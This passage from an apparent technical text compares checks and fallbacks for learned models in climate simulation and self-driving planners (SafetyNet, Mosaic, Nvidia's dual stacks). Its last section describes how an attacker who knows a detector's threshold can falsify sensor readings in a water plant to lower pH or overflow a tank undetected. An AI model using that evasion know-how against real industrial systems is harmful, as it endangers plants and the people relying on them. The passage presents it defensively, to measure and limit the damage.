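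In the version that crashed, the upper air over the tropics became steadily too warm before the temperature rose sharply. The box did not raise an alarm until the air was hotter than anything in the training data, and by then it was rejecting nearly every column near the equator. The physical model stopped the warming from running away, but the excess heat remained. The fitted detector flagged the unusual temperature profile much earlier and prevented the warming. Acting early also reduced the need for the fallback near the equator, where the correction could then stay on much of the time.

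A fitted detector with a much smaller *γ*, which draws a smoother and looser boundary around the training data, also acted late and left the heat in place. The outcome therefore depended on how closely the boundary followed the data, and a badly adjusted learned detector can have the same weakness as a box.

The physical model never developed this heat when run alone, because no corrections pushed it there. Falling back after a long drift therefore differs from using the fallback from the start. Similarly, a temperature in the server hall could be safe but too high for the thermostat program to recover from. Air also moves between columns, so corrections still active elsewhere may have kept disturbing the tropics.

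A coarse check is better suited to outputs that engineers can judge one at a time, such as a pedestrian's speed. If small errors accumulate, each step can pass the check while the system gets closer to failing. Narrowing all 79 ranges would raise an alarm sooner, but it would also reject many ordinary hot and cold days. Engineers could instead limit a combination of values, such as how quickly temperature falls with height, or check the average tropical temperature over a week. Climate researchers would have to test whether such rules raise an alarm early enough.

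### The correction was upside down

The researchers later discovered that a serious software error had caused the instability. The program had applied the wind corrections upside down, so the lowest level of each column received the correction meant for the highest. The 5.15 K figure is therefore evidence about using the box with a badly broken correction. The box was needed much less once the correction worked.

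The researchers repaired the error, weakened the corrections near the top of the atmosphere, and repeated the comparison with four networks trained from different random starting points. A detector was no longer necessary to prevent a crash. At 1.5 kilometres, the average temperature error was 1.31 K without a detector, 1.29 K with the box and 1.30 K with the detector fitted to temperature and humidity.

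The detectors still differed at about 12 kilometres, where the physical model alone had an error of 2.48 K and adding the unchecked learned correction raised it to 3.30 K. The box switched the correction off in only 0.6 percent of columns and left an error of 3.04 K, worse than the physical model alone. The fitted detector switched it off in 21 percent of columns and reduced the error to 1.24 K. The evidence therefore still favours the fitted detector over the box, but less strongly than the first results suggested.

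The fitted detector produced good results even with the upside-down correction, when nobody knew what was wrong. A check is meant to protect the system from unknown faults like this, but that protection also made the fault easier to overlook. A primary model that has to be switched off half the time deserves investigation, even if the whole system performs well.

### Moving the threshold

Sanford and colleagues also varied the cutoff of the fitted temperature detector in the original experiment. A very loose cutoff made the simulation behave like the unchecked correction, and a very strict one made it behave like the physical model. Errors were lowest when the detector rejected 40 to 60 percent of columns. Two detectors with smaller values of *γ* also worked best at intermediate cutoffs.

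With the repaired correction, the best threshold depended on the variable being predicted. Predictions of temperature at 1.5 kilometres were most accurate when the detector rejected about 20 percent of columns, while predictions of total water vapour were most accurate when it rejected about 60 percent. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and should expect to choose again after changing the primary model.

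Engineers often cannot run the complete system at every setting, but they can start by measuring what share of good data withheld from training the check rejects. In the repaired experiment, the best results generally came from the strictest cutoff that rejected no more than 5 percent of such data. The chosen detector rejected 2.6 percent of the withheld columns but 21 percent of those in the running simulation. If its false alarm rate was the same in both, false alarms accounted for about an eighth of the rejections in the simulation. Most of the others occurred because the simulation had moved away from the reference. But the withheld data came from the same year as the training data, so this test could not reveal false alarms in weather that did not occur that year.

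### Krasnopolsky's compound parameterization

Climate modellers call the simplified formulas for small-scale processes *parameterizations*. *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes* (Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues, 2008) describes a *compound parameterization*, which combines a neural network, the original physics code and a check that chooses between them.

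One neural network imitated the part of an American climate model that calculates how sunlight heats the air. It ran about 20 times faster than the original code but occasionally made large errors. A second network received the same inputs and predicted the size of the first network's error. If the predicted error exceeded 0.5 K per day, the original code did the calculation for that place and time. This threshold was roughly the average error plus two standard deviations, and the researchers confirmed it by running the model with several settings.

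On more than 100,000 test cases, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.87. The most extreme error fell from 46.1 to 9.5 K per day. In a 50-year simulation, the check eliminated a temporary doubling of typical errors around the 25th year, from about 0.07 to 0.14 K per day. The original code usually took over at only 0.05 to 0.1 percent of grid points.

The fallback here was the original code, which was slow but accurate by definition, since the network was meant to reproduce its results. A false alarm therefore only adds computing time. If the network takes a twentieth of the original time and the original code runs at 0.1 percent of points, the total is 5.1 percent of the original time, ignoring the time the second network takes, so the calculation is still almost 20 times faster. If the original code ran at 10 percent of points, the total would be 15 percent, and the calculation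 would be only about seven times faster.

For this reason Krasnopolsky and colleagues decided against simple physical and statistical tests like those that weather services use to check measurements. They judged that such tests raised too many false alarms and were not sensitive enough to local or new conditions. They accepted in principle the objection that anyone who can predict a network's errors should be able to correct them. In practice, though, the inputs have so many dimensions that nobody can produce examples of every rare situation, and bypassing a doubtful case is easier than understanding it. Their software saved the rejected cases so that the network could learn from them later.

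A model of ocean waves used another check. One network calculated how waves exchange energy, and a second reconstructed the first one's input from its output. If the reconstruction was poor, the input was probably unlike the training data, so the model switched to the exact calculation. Without the check, errors accumulated and the simulated waves failed to grow in a strong wind. The waves grew realistically when the check was on, and each stricter setting brought them closer to the exact result.

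This differs from the result of Sanford and colleagues, who found that accuracy was best at an intermediate setting. Their fallback had large errors of its own, so too many alarms made the simulation less accurate. The wave model's fallback was exact, so a stricter check only added computing time. It could add a lot, because the exact calculation takes at least 1,000 times as much computing as the rest of the wave model. Using it for 1 percent of cases would add at least ten times the computing of everything else.

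*Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator*, a later paper by Korean weather researchers, also reports that returning to the original code took considerably more time. Running the radiation calculation less often made up for this and preserved a 60-fold speed-up. *Effects of cloud microphysics on the universal performance* tested such a network after changing the cloud formulas in the surrounding model. In an idealised storm, its errors were 8.6 to 41.3 percent larger than with the formulas used in training. A compound parameterization reduced these errors by 26.5 to 50.4 percent.

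### Blending the two models

Researchers still return to the physical formulas when confidence is low. *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy from a machine learning model* (2026), a study of ocean eddies, lists this among recent ways to handle unfamiliar inputs. Another is to train the network with a penalty that keeps its predictions close to the training data.

A system can fall back partially by blending the learned output with the conventional one. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) blended a learned scheme for thunderstorms and other rising air with the conventional scheme in the ICON climate model. The network had been trained on data from a different climate model, so it was likely to encounter unfamiliar inputs.

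The network has two sets of outputs, one for its predictions and one for their expected error. The software ranks each expected error against those from a set of validation data. A percentile *q* of 35 means that the expected error is larger than in 35 percent of the validation cases. Two settings, *p*₀ and *p*₁, determine the weight *λ* of the learned scheme:

- If *q* is at or below *p*₀, the learned scheme has full weight.
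- If *q* is at or above *p*₁, the conventional scheme has full weight.
- In between, *λ* = 1 − (*q* − *p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

With settings of 10 and 60, a percentile of 35 gives *λ* = 0.5. If the learned scheme then predicts heating of 4 K per day and the conventional one predicts 2 K per day, the model uses 3 K per day.

Heuer and colleagues tried many combinations of these settings, and of penalties for breaking conservation laws during training, in simulations of one year. They then ran a few versions for 20 years. The table gives the error in average rainfall at each latitude, compared with observations, in millimetres per day:

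| Scheme | One year | 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Learned alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Blend, settings 10 and 60 | 0.387 | 0.380 |
| Blend, settings 10 and 80 | – | 0.375 |

The 10–60 blend had the lowest rainfall error in the one-year test. The researchers had chosen it from many candidates for that reason, so part of its lead was probably luck. Over 20 years, its advantage over the conventional scheme shrank from 0.104 to 0.002. The 10–80 blend, which relies more on the learned scheme, matched the observations best, but only by 0.007.

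The conventional scheme did better on other measures. Over the 20 years, its typical local temperature error was 1.37 K, against 1.54 K for the 10–60 blend, and its local rainfall error was also smaller. The blend had a smaller average temperature bias, −0.26 K against 0.50 K, but places that were too warm and too cold partly cancelled out in that average. Blended simulations also ran about half as fast, since both schemes had to run and the network needed a lot of computation.

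The blend did not make the simulations stable either. The original learned schemes failed after one and a half to three years. Heuer and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the inputs during training, so that the network responded smoothly to small changes. With this training, the learned scheme ran for 20 years even without blending.

The learned scheme's estimate of its own error may explain why blending had not been enough. With settings of 10 and 60, the scheme would have had an average weight of 0.35 if its predicted errors in ICON had been distributed as they were on the validation data. The actual average was 0.67, which means the network predicted smaller errors in ICON, a model it was not trained on, than on validation data that resembled its training data. ICON may have produced easier situations, but Heuer and colleagues suspect that the network was overconfident.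 They acknowledge that a separate detector like the one Sanford and colleagues used might be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, although their own method is easier to build.

They also expect the weight to shift towards the conventional scheme in a warmer climate, where more inputs would be unfamiliar. This protects against bad predictions, but because the two schemes have different biases, a gradual shift between them could look like a change in the climate.

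### Hard switching or blending

Sanford and colleagues compared the two methods using the same detector and the original, upside-down correction. The hard switch gave a temperature error of 1.58 K. Six gradual versions gave errors between 1.45 and 1.61 K, but all six were slightly worse for water vapour. Each version was simulated only once, so differences this small do not show which method is better.

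Blending removes sudden jumps. Under a hard switch, a tiny change in a column can turn off a strong correction, and similar neighbouring columns can receive very different treatment. A gradual weight also avoids the rapid alternation that a single switching threshold can cause.

The disadvantage of blending is that a suspect output keeps some influence. If a faulty network outputs heating of 1,000 K per day and has a weight of 0.1, it still contributes 100 K per day, whereas a hard switch would remove it. A blend therefore also needs limits on the learned output, and it should give no weight to an output that breaks a physical law.

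Blending two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road, and a car must pass at least 2 metres to the left or right of its centre. The primary model plans to pass 2.5 metres to the left, and the fallback plans to pass 2.5 metres to the right. Weighting the two plans equally would steer the car straight into the obstacle, and any weight between 0.1 and 0.9 for the primary model would bring the car closer than 2 metres. Averaging "climb" and "descend" in an aircraft would be just as dangerous.

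Blending is safe when the set of safe actions is *convex*, meaning that every action between two safe actions is also safe. An upper limit on a car's acceleration gives a convex set, since a weighted average of two values below the limit is also below it. Conservation laws that only add up gains and losses also give convex sets. For example, if two schemes each conserve energy in a column, their weighted average does too.

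In Heuer and colleagues' one-year tests, the conventional scheme conserved energy almost perfectly, while the learned scheme alone had an average imbalance of 26 watts per square metre. Blending the two with a weight of about 0.65 on that learned scheme would have left an imbalance of roughly 17. The actual blend had an imbalance of 1, mainly because its network was trained with a penalty for breaking conservation laws, unlike the network tested alone.

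Averaging the two controllers' actions can also be unsafe over several steps, because each controller's plan may be safe only if carried out in full, and the blend follows neither. Engineers who blend actions should therefore check each combined action before it takes effect, including whether the fallback could still recover afterwards. If the action fails this check, the system should switch completely to the fallback.

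## Measuring what safety costs in performance: learned driving

Evidence on how much a check reduces a self-driving car's performance comes mainly from simulated traffic and short road tests with a human ready to take over, because developers cannot try every threshold on public roads the way climate researchers did in simulation.

Counting the crashes that a check prevents is not enough, because a car that never leaves its parking space has no crashes. Developers also need to measure the *time in fallback*, meaning the share of driving time in which the fallback is in charge, and the progress the car loses. They should also test how well the fallback drives alone. Suppose three versions of a system cover the same 1,000 miles of simulated city streets:

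| Version | Collisions | Driving time | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 20 | 40 hours | 0% |
| Fallback alone | 4 | 50 hours | 100% |
| Learned planner with check and fallback | 5 | 42 hours | 8% |

The check and fallback prevent 15 of the learned planner's collisions and add two hours. Using the fallback all the time would prevent one more collision and add another eight hours. If the fallback alone had needed only 42 hours, there would be no reason to use the learned planner, but developers would find this out only by running the fallback alone.

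### How SafetyNet checks a planned path

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), from Toyota's Woven Planet, describes a car that combines a learned planner with a rule-based fallback. The system is unrelated to the Safety Nets for aircraft. The planner is a neural network trained on 300 hours of expert driving. It takes a list of what the car's perception software has found, including nearby road users, traffic lights and obstacles, together with a map and the route. It produces a path, with a position, speed and acceleration for each moment of the next few seconds.

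Ordinary software then applies three kinds of check to the path:

- **Feasibility.** Acceleration, steering and sudden changes in either must stay within limits that the developers obtained by testing the real vehicle. They usually set stricter limits to keep the ride comfortable.
- **Legality.** The car must not run a red light or stop sign, violate another driver's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
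- **Collision.** The path must not overlap the predicted position of another road user, or bring the car too close in distance or time.

If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the software generates simple paths along the lane that hold a steady speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. It discards any that fail the same checks and chooses the one nearest to the learned path:

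*τ* = argmin ‖*τ*ᴸ − *τ*ᵢ‖₂

Here *τ*ᴸ is the learned path and each *τ*ᵢ is a candidate. The distance between two paths is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each moment.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and the learned planner proposes to keep that speed, which would put it 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. A lorry is blocking the lane 28 metres ahead, so this path fails the checks. Braking gently at 2 m/s² would put the car at 9, 16 and 21 metres, and braking hard at 8 m/s² would put it at 6, 6.25 and 6.25 metres. Comparing positions alone, the gentle path is √(1² + 4² + 9²) = 9.9 metres from the learned one, and the hard stop is 27.7 metres away. The software therefore chooses gentle braking if it passes the checks.

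This rule keeps as much of the learned plan as possible and avoids an emergency stop when a milder response is enough. But the smallest change often leaves the least room for error. Gentle braking stops the car 3 metres from the lorry, so the car hits it if the perception software has placed the lorry 4 metres too far away. Hard braking would leave almost 22 metres.

### What SafetyNet gained and lost

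Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded traffic that they had not used for training, divided into scenes of 25 seconds. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 miles:

| Event | Learned planner alone | With checks and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
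| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the road edge counted as a "collision", so not every collision would have been a crash. Driving counted as overly passive if the car was more than 5 metres per second slower than the human driver in the recording and had fallen behind the human's position.

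For every 1,000 miles, the checks and fallback prevented about 87 collisions and added about 63 cases of passive driving. Vitelli and colleagues consider the added caution a necessary trade-off. Their count does not measure the time lost, though, because a scene counts once whether the car hesitates briefly or blocks a junction for 20 seconds. Extra minutes per trip would be a better measure.

Most of the passive driving came from the learned planner itself. More training data eventually stopped helping. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this to *causal confusion*, where a network mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. For example, a network might learn that a stationary car should stay stationary, because stationary cars in the recordings usually do.

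They also trained planners on only 5, 50 and 150 hours of driving. Without the fallback, those trained on less than 50 hours drove erratically, and some did not move at all. With the fallback, safety events stayed close to zero however little training the planner had received. This helps developers test immature planners, but it also makes a low collision count weak evidence that the planner is good. An update could make the planner much worse without causing more collisions, so developers should also watch for a rise in the time spent in fallback.

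On more than 150 miles of public roads in central San Francisco, with human safety drivers supervising, the fallback controlled the car for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. The paper does not divide this time into necessary interventions and false alarms. Some of the alarms in simulation were justified. When Vitelli and colleagues reviewed them by hand, they found that the learned planner cut corners and treated long vehicles, such as buses, as if they were car-sized.

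The road test was too short to measure safety. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would average 0.7 collisions in 150 miles, and about half of such tests would have no collisions.

### The failure case and the missing comparison

In one simulated failure, the car followed a learned path that had passed every check but ran close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. No check limited how close the car could come to the line, and the collision check did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. The path was safe only if the other driver behaved as predicted. A check based on Sha's Simplex architecture would also have tested whether the fallback could still keep the car safe if the driver behaved differently.

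The learned planner, the checks and the fallback all depend on the same perception software. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, all three operate as if the road were clear, which is a common-cause failure. The simulation could not reveal such errors because it treated the software's recorded output as a true description of the scene. The collision rate on real roads could therefore be higher than in the table.

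Vitelli and colleagues conclude that learned planners can handle more complex situations than rule-based ones, but they do not report how their fallback would have driven alone. The fallback chooses the candidate nearest to the learned path, so testing it alone would have required another target, such as the centre of the lane at the speed limit. Without that comparison, their results show that the fallback improves the learned planner, but not whether the combined system drives better than the fallback would alone.

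### Mosaic and the score of each planner alone

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, April 2026) makes this comparison for a system that combines two planners. One, FlowDrive*, is a learned planner with some hand-written steps for choosing its final path; FlowDrive is the version without those steps. The other, PDM-Closed, is rule-based. It generates 15 paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each path assuming other road users keep their current speed and direction, and picks the best.

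At every time step, Mosaic does the following:

1. Both planners propose a path.
2. A check rejects any path that it predicts would cause a collision within two seconds for which the car would be at fault.
3. The software scores the remaining paths and follows the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it follows the learned one.
4. If the check has rejected both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

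The score is zero if the car would be completely off the road at every moment, for example, and it falls if the car would barely move. It is otherwise based mainly on a weighted average:

(7*T* + 5*P* + 2*C*) / 14

*T* measures the time before a possible collision, *P* progress and *C* comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the car has two fully comfortable paths. The faster one, with *T* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.9, scores 0.76, and the slower one, with *T* = 1 and *P* = 0.6, scores 0.86, so the car takes the slower path. The weights set how much progress the car will give up for safety, with an extra 0.1 of *T* making up for a loss of 0.14 of *P*. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the weights for time and progress, Mosaic's test result changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100.

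They used two sets of simulated scenarios. Val14 contains 1,118 scenarios from a large collection of recorded traffic, and interPlan contains 80 unusual ones, such as crashed cars, roadworks and pedestrians who step into the road. Val14 has one version in which other vehicles replay their recorded movements and another in which they react to the car. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort:

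| Planner | Val14, traffic replayed | Val14, traffic reacts | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive (learned) | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive* (learned, with some rules) | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic (PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*) | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, beat the purely learned FlowDrive on all three tests, so a simpler planner is not necessarily less capable. FlowDrive* beat PDM-Closed overall, but when both used Mosaic's check, PDM-Closed scored higher in medium and heavy traffic on interPlan, at about 61 against about 40.

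GIGAFLOW, a learned planner trained entirely by practising in simulation, scored 93.8 on Val14 with reacting traffic. That is more than PDM-Closed or FlowDrive* and only slightly less than Mosaic. Developers therefore have to measure both planners to decide which should be the fallback.

Mosaic's largest gain was on interPlan, but the evidence is thin because each type of situation has only ten scenarios. In the scenarios with crashed cars, each planner alone scored zero, while Mosaic averaged 29.8. Success in as few as three of the ten could produce that average.

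Le Large and colleagues also separated the effect of the check from that of the second planner, using Val14 with reacting traffic:

| Version | Collisions at fault | Scenarios with a score of zero | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with check | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive* with check | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners with check | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

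The check prevented most of the avoidable collisions. The second planner did not prevent any more, but it improved performance by reducing the number of scenarios that ended with a score of zero. Of the 16 remaining collisions, ten were unavoidable because of faults in the test, such as scenarios that began just before a crash. In two more, the other vehicle was to blame. The other four resulted from perception errors or from the check's assumption that other road users keep their speed and direction.

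Combining the planners also has drawbacks. In four of the 14 types of situation on Val14, Mosaic scored lower than the better of its two planners, by up to 2.4 points. It took 2.0 seconds of computation per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive* alone and 1.4 for PDM-Closed alone.

### When both planners fail together

The share of time spent in fallback depends on which part of the system counts as the fallback. PDM-Closed supplied the chosen path in 28.8 percent of time steps, usually because its path scored higher, not because the learned path had failed the check. The emergency stop was in control in only 0.12 percent of time steps. Neither figure is comparable with SafetyNet's 7.9 percent, because SafetyNet's fallback drove only after a failed check.

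The check rejected FlowDrive*'s path in 0.37 percent of steps and PDM-Closed's in 0.45 percent. If these rejections had been independent, the check would have rejected both paths in 0.0017 percent of steps, but the actual figure was about 70 times higher. When the check rejected the learned path, the rule-based planner had an acceptable one only about two thirds of the time. Both paths can be rejected together when a vehicle suddenly crosses the road, which is hard for any planner to handle, or when the shared check makes an error.

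All of Mosaic's results come from simulation without real sensors. Its developers designed the scoring formula to resemble the test's marking scheme, and both planners were already specialised for the same family of tests. The comparison between versions is still informative, but the scores do not show how safely any version would drive on a real road.

### Needless braking

The most dangerous false alarm for a car is one that makes it brake hard on a clear road, because a driver following more closely than the following-distance formula allows may rear-end it.

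Mosaic's emergency stop does not have to pass a check. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024), which describes Mosaic's decision method, explains that the last resort must be simple and reliable enough to work without knowledge of the surroundings. The stop is therefore available even when everything else has failed, but it does not account for surrounding traffic, such as a lorry close behind.

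The car therefore first tries to continue its last planned manoeuvre, then follows a fail-safe path prepared in advance, and makes an emergency stop only if neither is suitable. In one simulated test, the car planned to change lanes in front of a fast vehicle. Without a check, it moved over and the two collided 3.4 seconds later. When the check was used, the car slowed down in its own lane until the other vehicle had passed.

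That check considered every position the other vehicle could reach under worst-case assumptions, whereas Mosaic's check assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. The worst-case version can account for a driver who suddenly accelerates, but it will also reject many lane changes that would have been safe. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that the system's safety depends mainly on the assumptions in the check. How much progress the system loses also depends on those assumptions.

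A car checks its plan so often that even a very low false alarm rate can be too high. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, one false alarm in 100,000 checks would cause a needless stop about every 2.8 hours. Engineers could require two rejections in a row before the car brakes, which would delay a necessary stop by a tenth of a second, or 2 metres at 20 metres per second. But this doesn't help if the perception software reports an object that isn't there for several readings. Five of the remaining collisions in Mosaic's test involved such false or unstable detections, and braking for one on a real road would be a needless stop.

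Needless stops were probably rare in Mosaic's test. The emergency stop was active in 197 time steps, and removing the check caused 24 more collisions. That is about eight steps of braking for each collision prevented, and a single stop usually lasts several steps. But danger is less frequent in everyday driving than in scenarios chosen to test a planner, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

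A check can also reduce harsh braking, as it did in SafetyNet, probably because its feasibility limits covered sudden changes in acceleration. The software therefore replaced many of the learned planner's abrupt stops with smoother ones. Developers should count every needless stop, whichever part of the system causes it, and record whether another vehicle was close behind.

### Nvidia's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

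A similar design is now in production cars. The driver-assistance system in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses Nvidia software with two complete sets of driving programs, or *stacks*. An end-to-end learned stack turns camera images directly into a planned path. A classical stack uses separate components for tasks such as recognising objects and planning a path, and engineers can verify each component against an established safety standard. According to Nvidia, the classical stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, so it should protect against some perception errors that SafetyNet could not detect.

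In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the system switches between its learned and classical driving stacks. The learned stack drives when a "policy and safety evaluator" has high confidence that the stack can handle the situation safely. Otherwise, the classical stack takes over.

Other accounts describe the choice differently. In The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Xinzhou Wu, who runs Nvidia's car business, said that the classical stack tests every path from the learned stack for safety. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car takes the safer and more comfortable of the two paths. The system may do all three, but the differences matter because a confidence estimate can be wrong in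 unfamiliar situations. Testing each path for safety resembles SafetyNet, and choosing the better path resembles Mosaic.

The classical stack is also slower. Wu said such a stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds, while the learned one takes less than 100. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 6 metres in 300 milliseconds and 2 metres in 100. If the fallback has to work out a new path after an alarm, the trigger must allow for the extra 4 metres. Running both stacks all the time, as Nvidia does, reduces this delay.

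The two stacks may still share hardware. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single chip, though Huang spoke of two. If the stacks share a chip or cameras, a hardware fault or glare from a low sun could affect both.

Nvidia has published the general design, but neither its announcement nor its product page gives a figure for how often the car switches to the classical stack. The only indication is a remark by Nvidia's Sarah Tariq, reported by RoboHorizon, that the chosen path is usually the learned stack's. "Usually" could mean 60 percent of the time or 99.99 percent. To judge how much performance the design gives up, an outsider would also need to know what share of the switches were false alarms and how well the classical stack performs alone.

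In an interview reported by S&P Global, Nvidia said that its driving software contains tens of thousands of monitors for errors and corrupted data. Even if each of 20,000 monitors raised only one false alarm in 10,000 hours of driving, the car would have two an hour. Most of these might only cause the software to ignore one result, so the number of alarms would not show how often the classical stack takes over.

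Test drives suggest how much progress is lost but don't measure it. In La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (2026), a journalist who had tried the system in San Jose reports that it tended to wait and left gaps in traffic unused. *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes' advanced new driver assist* notes that the car takes so long to stop at stop signs that it irritates drivers behind. During a later drive in Berlin, La Rocco saw no need for the driver to intervene, but the car once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. A cautious system can therefore still make aggressive mistakes. These accounts don't show which stack was driving at the time.

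The driver must supervise the system at all times and is another fallback, so a low crash rate in these cars would not show that the two stacks are safe by themselves. Nvidia would also have to report how often drivers took over.

### Whether to drop hand-written layers

Some developers want learned models to do all the driving, partly because of the work that rules require. Vitelli and colleagues explain that engineers have to add or adjust rules for each new situation, and that this work grows as the car moves to new places, whereas a learned planner can improve with more data. Alex Kendall, who runs the driving-software company Wayve, makes a related argument in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve wants one large model that adapts quickly to many manufacturers and vehicles, because building a separate network for each would overload the company.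 Hand-written rules for each vehicle or country would bring back some of that work.

A second reason is that as the primary model improves, a check has fewer failures to prevent but still raises as many false alarms. In the earlier reliability example with 1 percent false alarms, the check and fallback made the system safer when the learned model gave a dangerous output once in 10,000 decisions. If the model improved to fewer than one dangerous output in about 95,000 decisions, the same check and fallback would cause more failures than they prevented, and they would still slow the car down.

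This is a good argument for improving or removing a particular check, but the developers first have to show that the model is that reliable. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 285,000 representative decisions without a dangerous output. Huang gave the same reason for keeping a second stack, saying nobody can know a learned driver is perfectly safe without driving it forever. In its safety report, Nvidia likewise favours large, unified driving models but calls for guardrails around them. Wu expects to keep the classical stack even for cars that drive without human supervision.

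The published tests support this reply for the learned planners tested. In SafetyNet, collisions fell only slowly as the training data increased, even though the planner's average error against human drivers' paths, four seconds ahead, fell from 2.52 metres with 5 hours of training data to 1.18 metres with 300. In Mosaic, removing the check more than doubled the collisions. The best evidence against the reply is GIGAFLOW, which came within 0.4 points of Mosaic without hand-written rules, but its overall score does not show how many of its remaining failures a check would have prevented.

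The disagreement is partly about which hand-written layer to drop. Magnus Östberg, the head of software at Mercedes-Benz, says in the account of the CLA's road demonstration that the car's driving software is no longer rule-based, yet Nvidia's classical stack still runs beside the learned one. Rules are largely no longer used to choose how to drive, but they are still used to check the result. Removing a rule-based planner reduces performance only if the planner sometimes finds a better path, as PDM-Closed did. If the check is removed, the car loses protection against rare errors, which are the hardest to find in testing.

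Developers can evaluate a check by running it in shadow mode, where it records every path it would have rejected but does not intervene, while the learned planner drives under human supervision. If reviewers find no real danger in thousands of rejected paths, the check's safety benefit probably doesn't justify the lost performance in those conditions. If even a few rejections would have prevented a crash, developers should reduce the check's false alarms before they consider removing it.

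## Defending the check and the fallback against an attacker

Engineers can estimate how often accidental errors happen by counting them in trials. This does not work for errors caused by an attacker, who chooses when they happen and looks for ones the check misses. A check that misses 5 percent of accidental errors may miss every error in an attack, because an attacker who finds an error that passes can repeat it.

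An attacker might cause harm in steps small enough to pass the check, falsify measurements so that a dangerous situation looks safe, or provoke false alarms to force the system onto its weaker fallback. Protecting against one of these attacks can make another easier. For example, a stricter threshold limits the harm that can pass the check but makes false alarms easier to provoke.

### Measuring the damage a check allows

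The ten-degree rule for the server hall would accept falsified readings that stayed at 24°C all afternoon while the hall overheated. An attacker can keep every false value plausible, so engineers need to know how much damage an attack can do without breaking the rule.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a way to measure this. In the systems they studied, software predicts each sensor reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm if the reading is too far from the prediction. They assume that the attacker controls a sensor or an actuator (a device such as a pump or valve) and knows the model, the test and the threshold. For each threshold, they measure two things:

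- the most that an undetected attacker can shift a quantity that matters for safety in a given time
- the average time between false alarms in normal operation

If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one is the one that allows less damage.

The more usual measure is the detection rate, the share of test attacks that a detector catches. It depends heavily on which attacks the testers try. In a room-sized water treatment plant, Urbina and colleagues tried some simple attacks on the equipment that controls acidity, and a detector with a linear model caught them all. But an attacker who knew the threshold could lower the water's pH from about 7 to below 5, acidic enough to damage filters and pipes, without triggering an alarm. This attacker adapts to every threshold, so the detection rate is always zero and cannot help engineers choose between thresholds. The damage the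 attacker can do varies with the threshold, because a stricter one forces the attacker to stay closer to the plant's normal behaviour.

The time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false alarm rate, because at the same rate, a check that runs more often raises more false alarms.

### Adding up small deviations

Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed tested each reading separately. The alternative is to keep a running total of the deviations:

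*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − *δ*)

Here *r*ₖ is the difference between a reading and its prediction, and *δ* is an allowance slightly larger than the average difference in normal operation. When the total *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*, the software raises an alarm and resets *S* to zero.

Suppose software reads the level of a water tank once a second and predicts each reading from the previous one, so an attacker's false changes accumulate. If the check lets each reading differ from its prediction by up to 0.5 litres, the attacker can hide up to 30 litres over 60 readings. If the check instead keeps a running total of the differences, subtracts an allowance of 0.1 litres per reading, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1 litre, the attacker can hide at most 1 + 60 × 0.1 = 7 litres.

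Urbina and colleagues compared the two methods on a real tank. Its controller closed the inlet when the reading reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so an attacker had to hide a rise of 0.3 metres. They ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. When the software tested each reading separately, only a threshold strict enough to cause very frequent false alarms could prevent an overflow. The running total prevented an overflow with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That figure is rough, because eight hours of normal operation would contain only about three such alarms.

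A more accurate model of the plant also reduces the damage an undetected attacker can do. With the best model of the water's acidity, the attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5, compared with less than three minutes for two simpler models. No model prevented this indefinitely, so the check only gave more time for something else to reveal the attack, such as a worker testing the water by hand.

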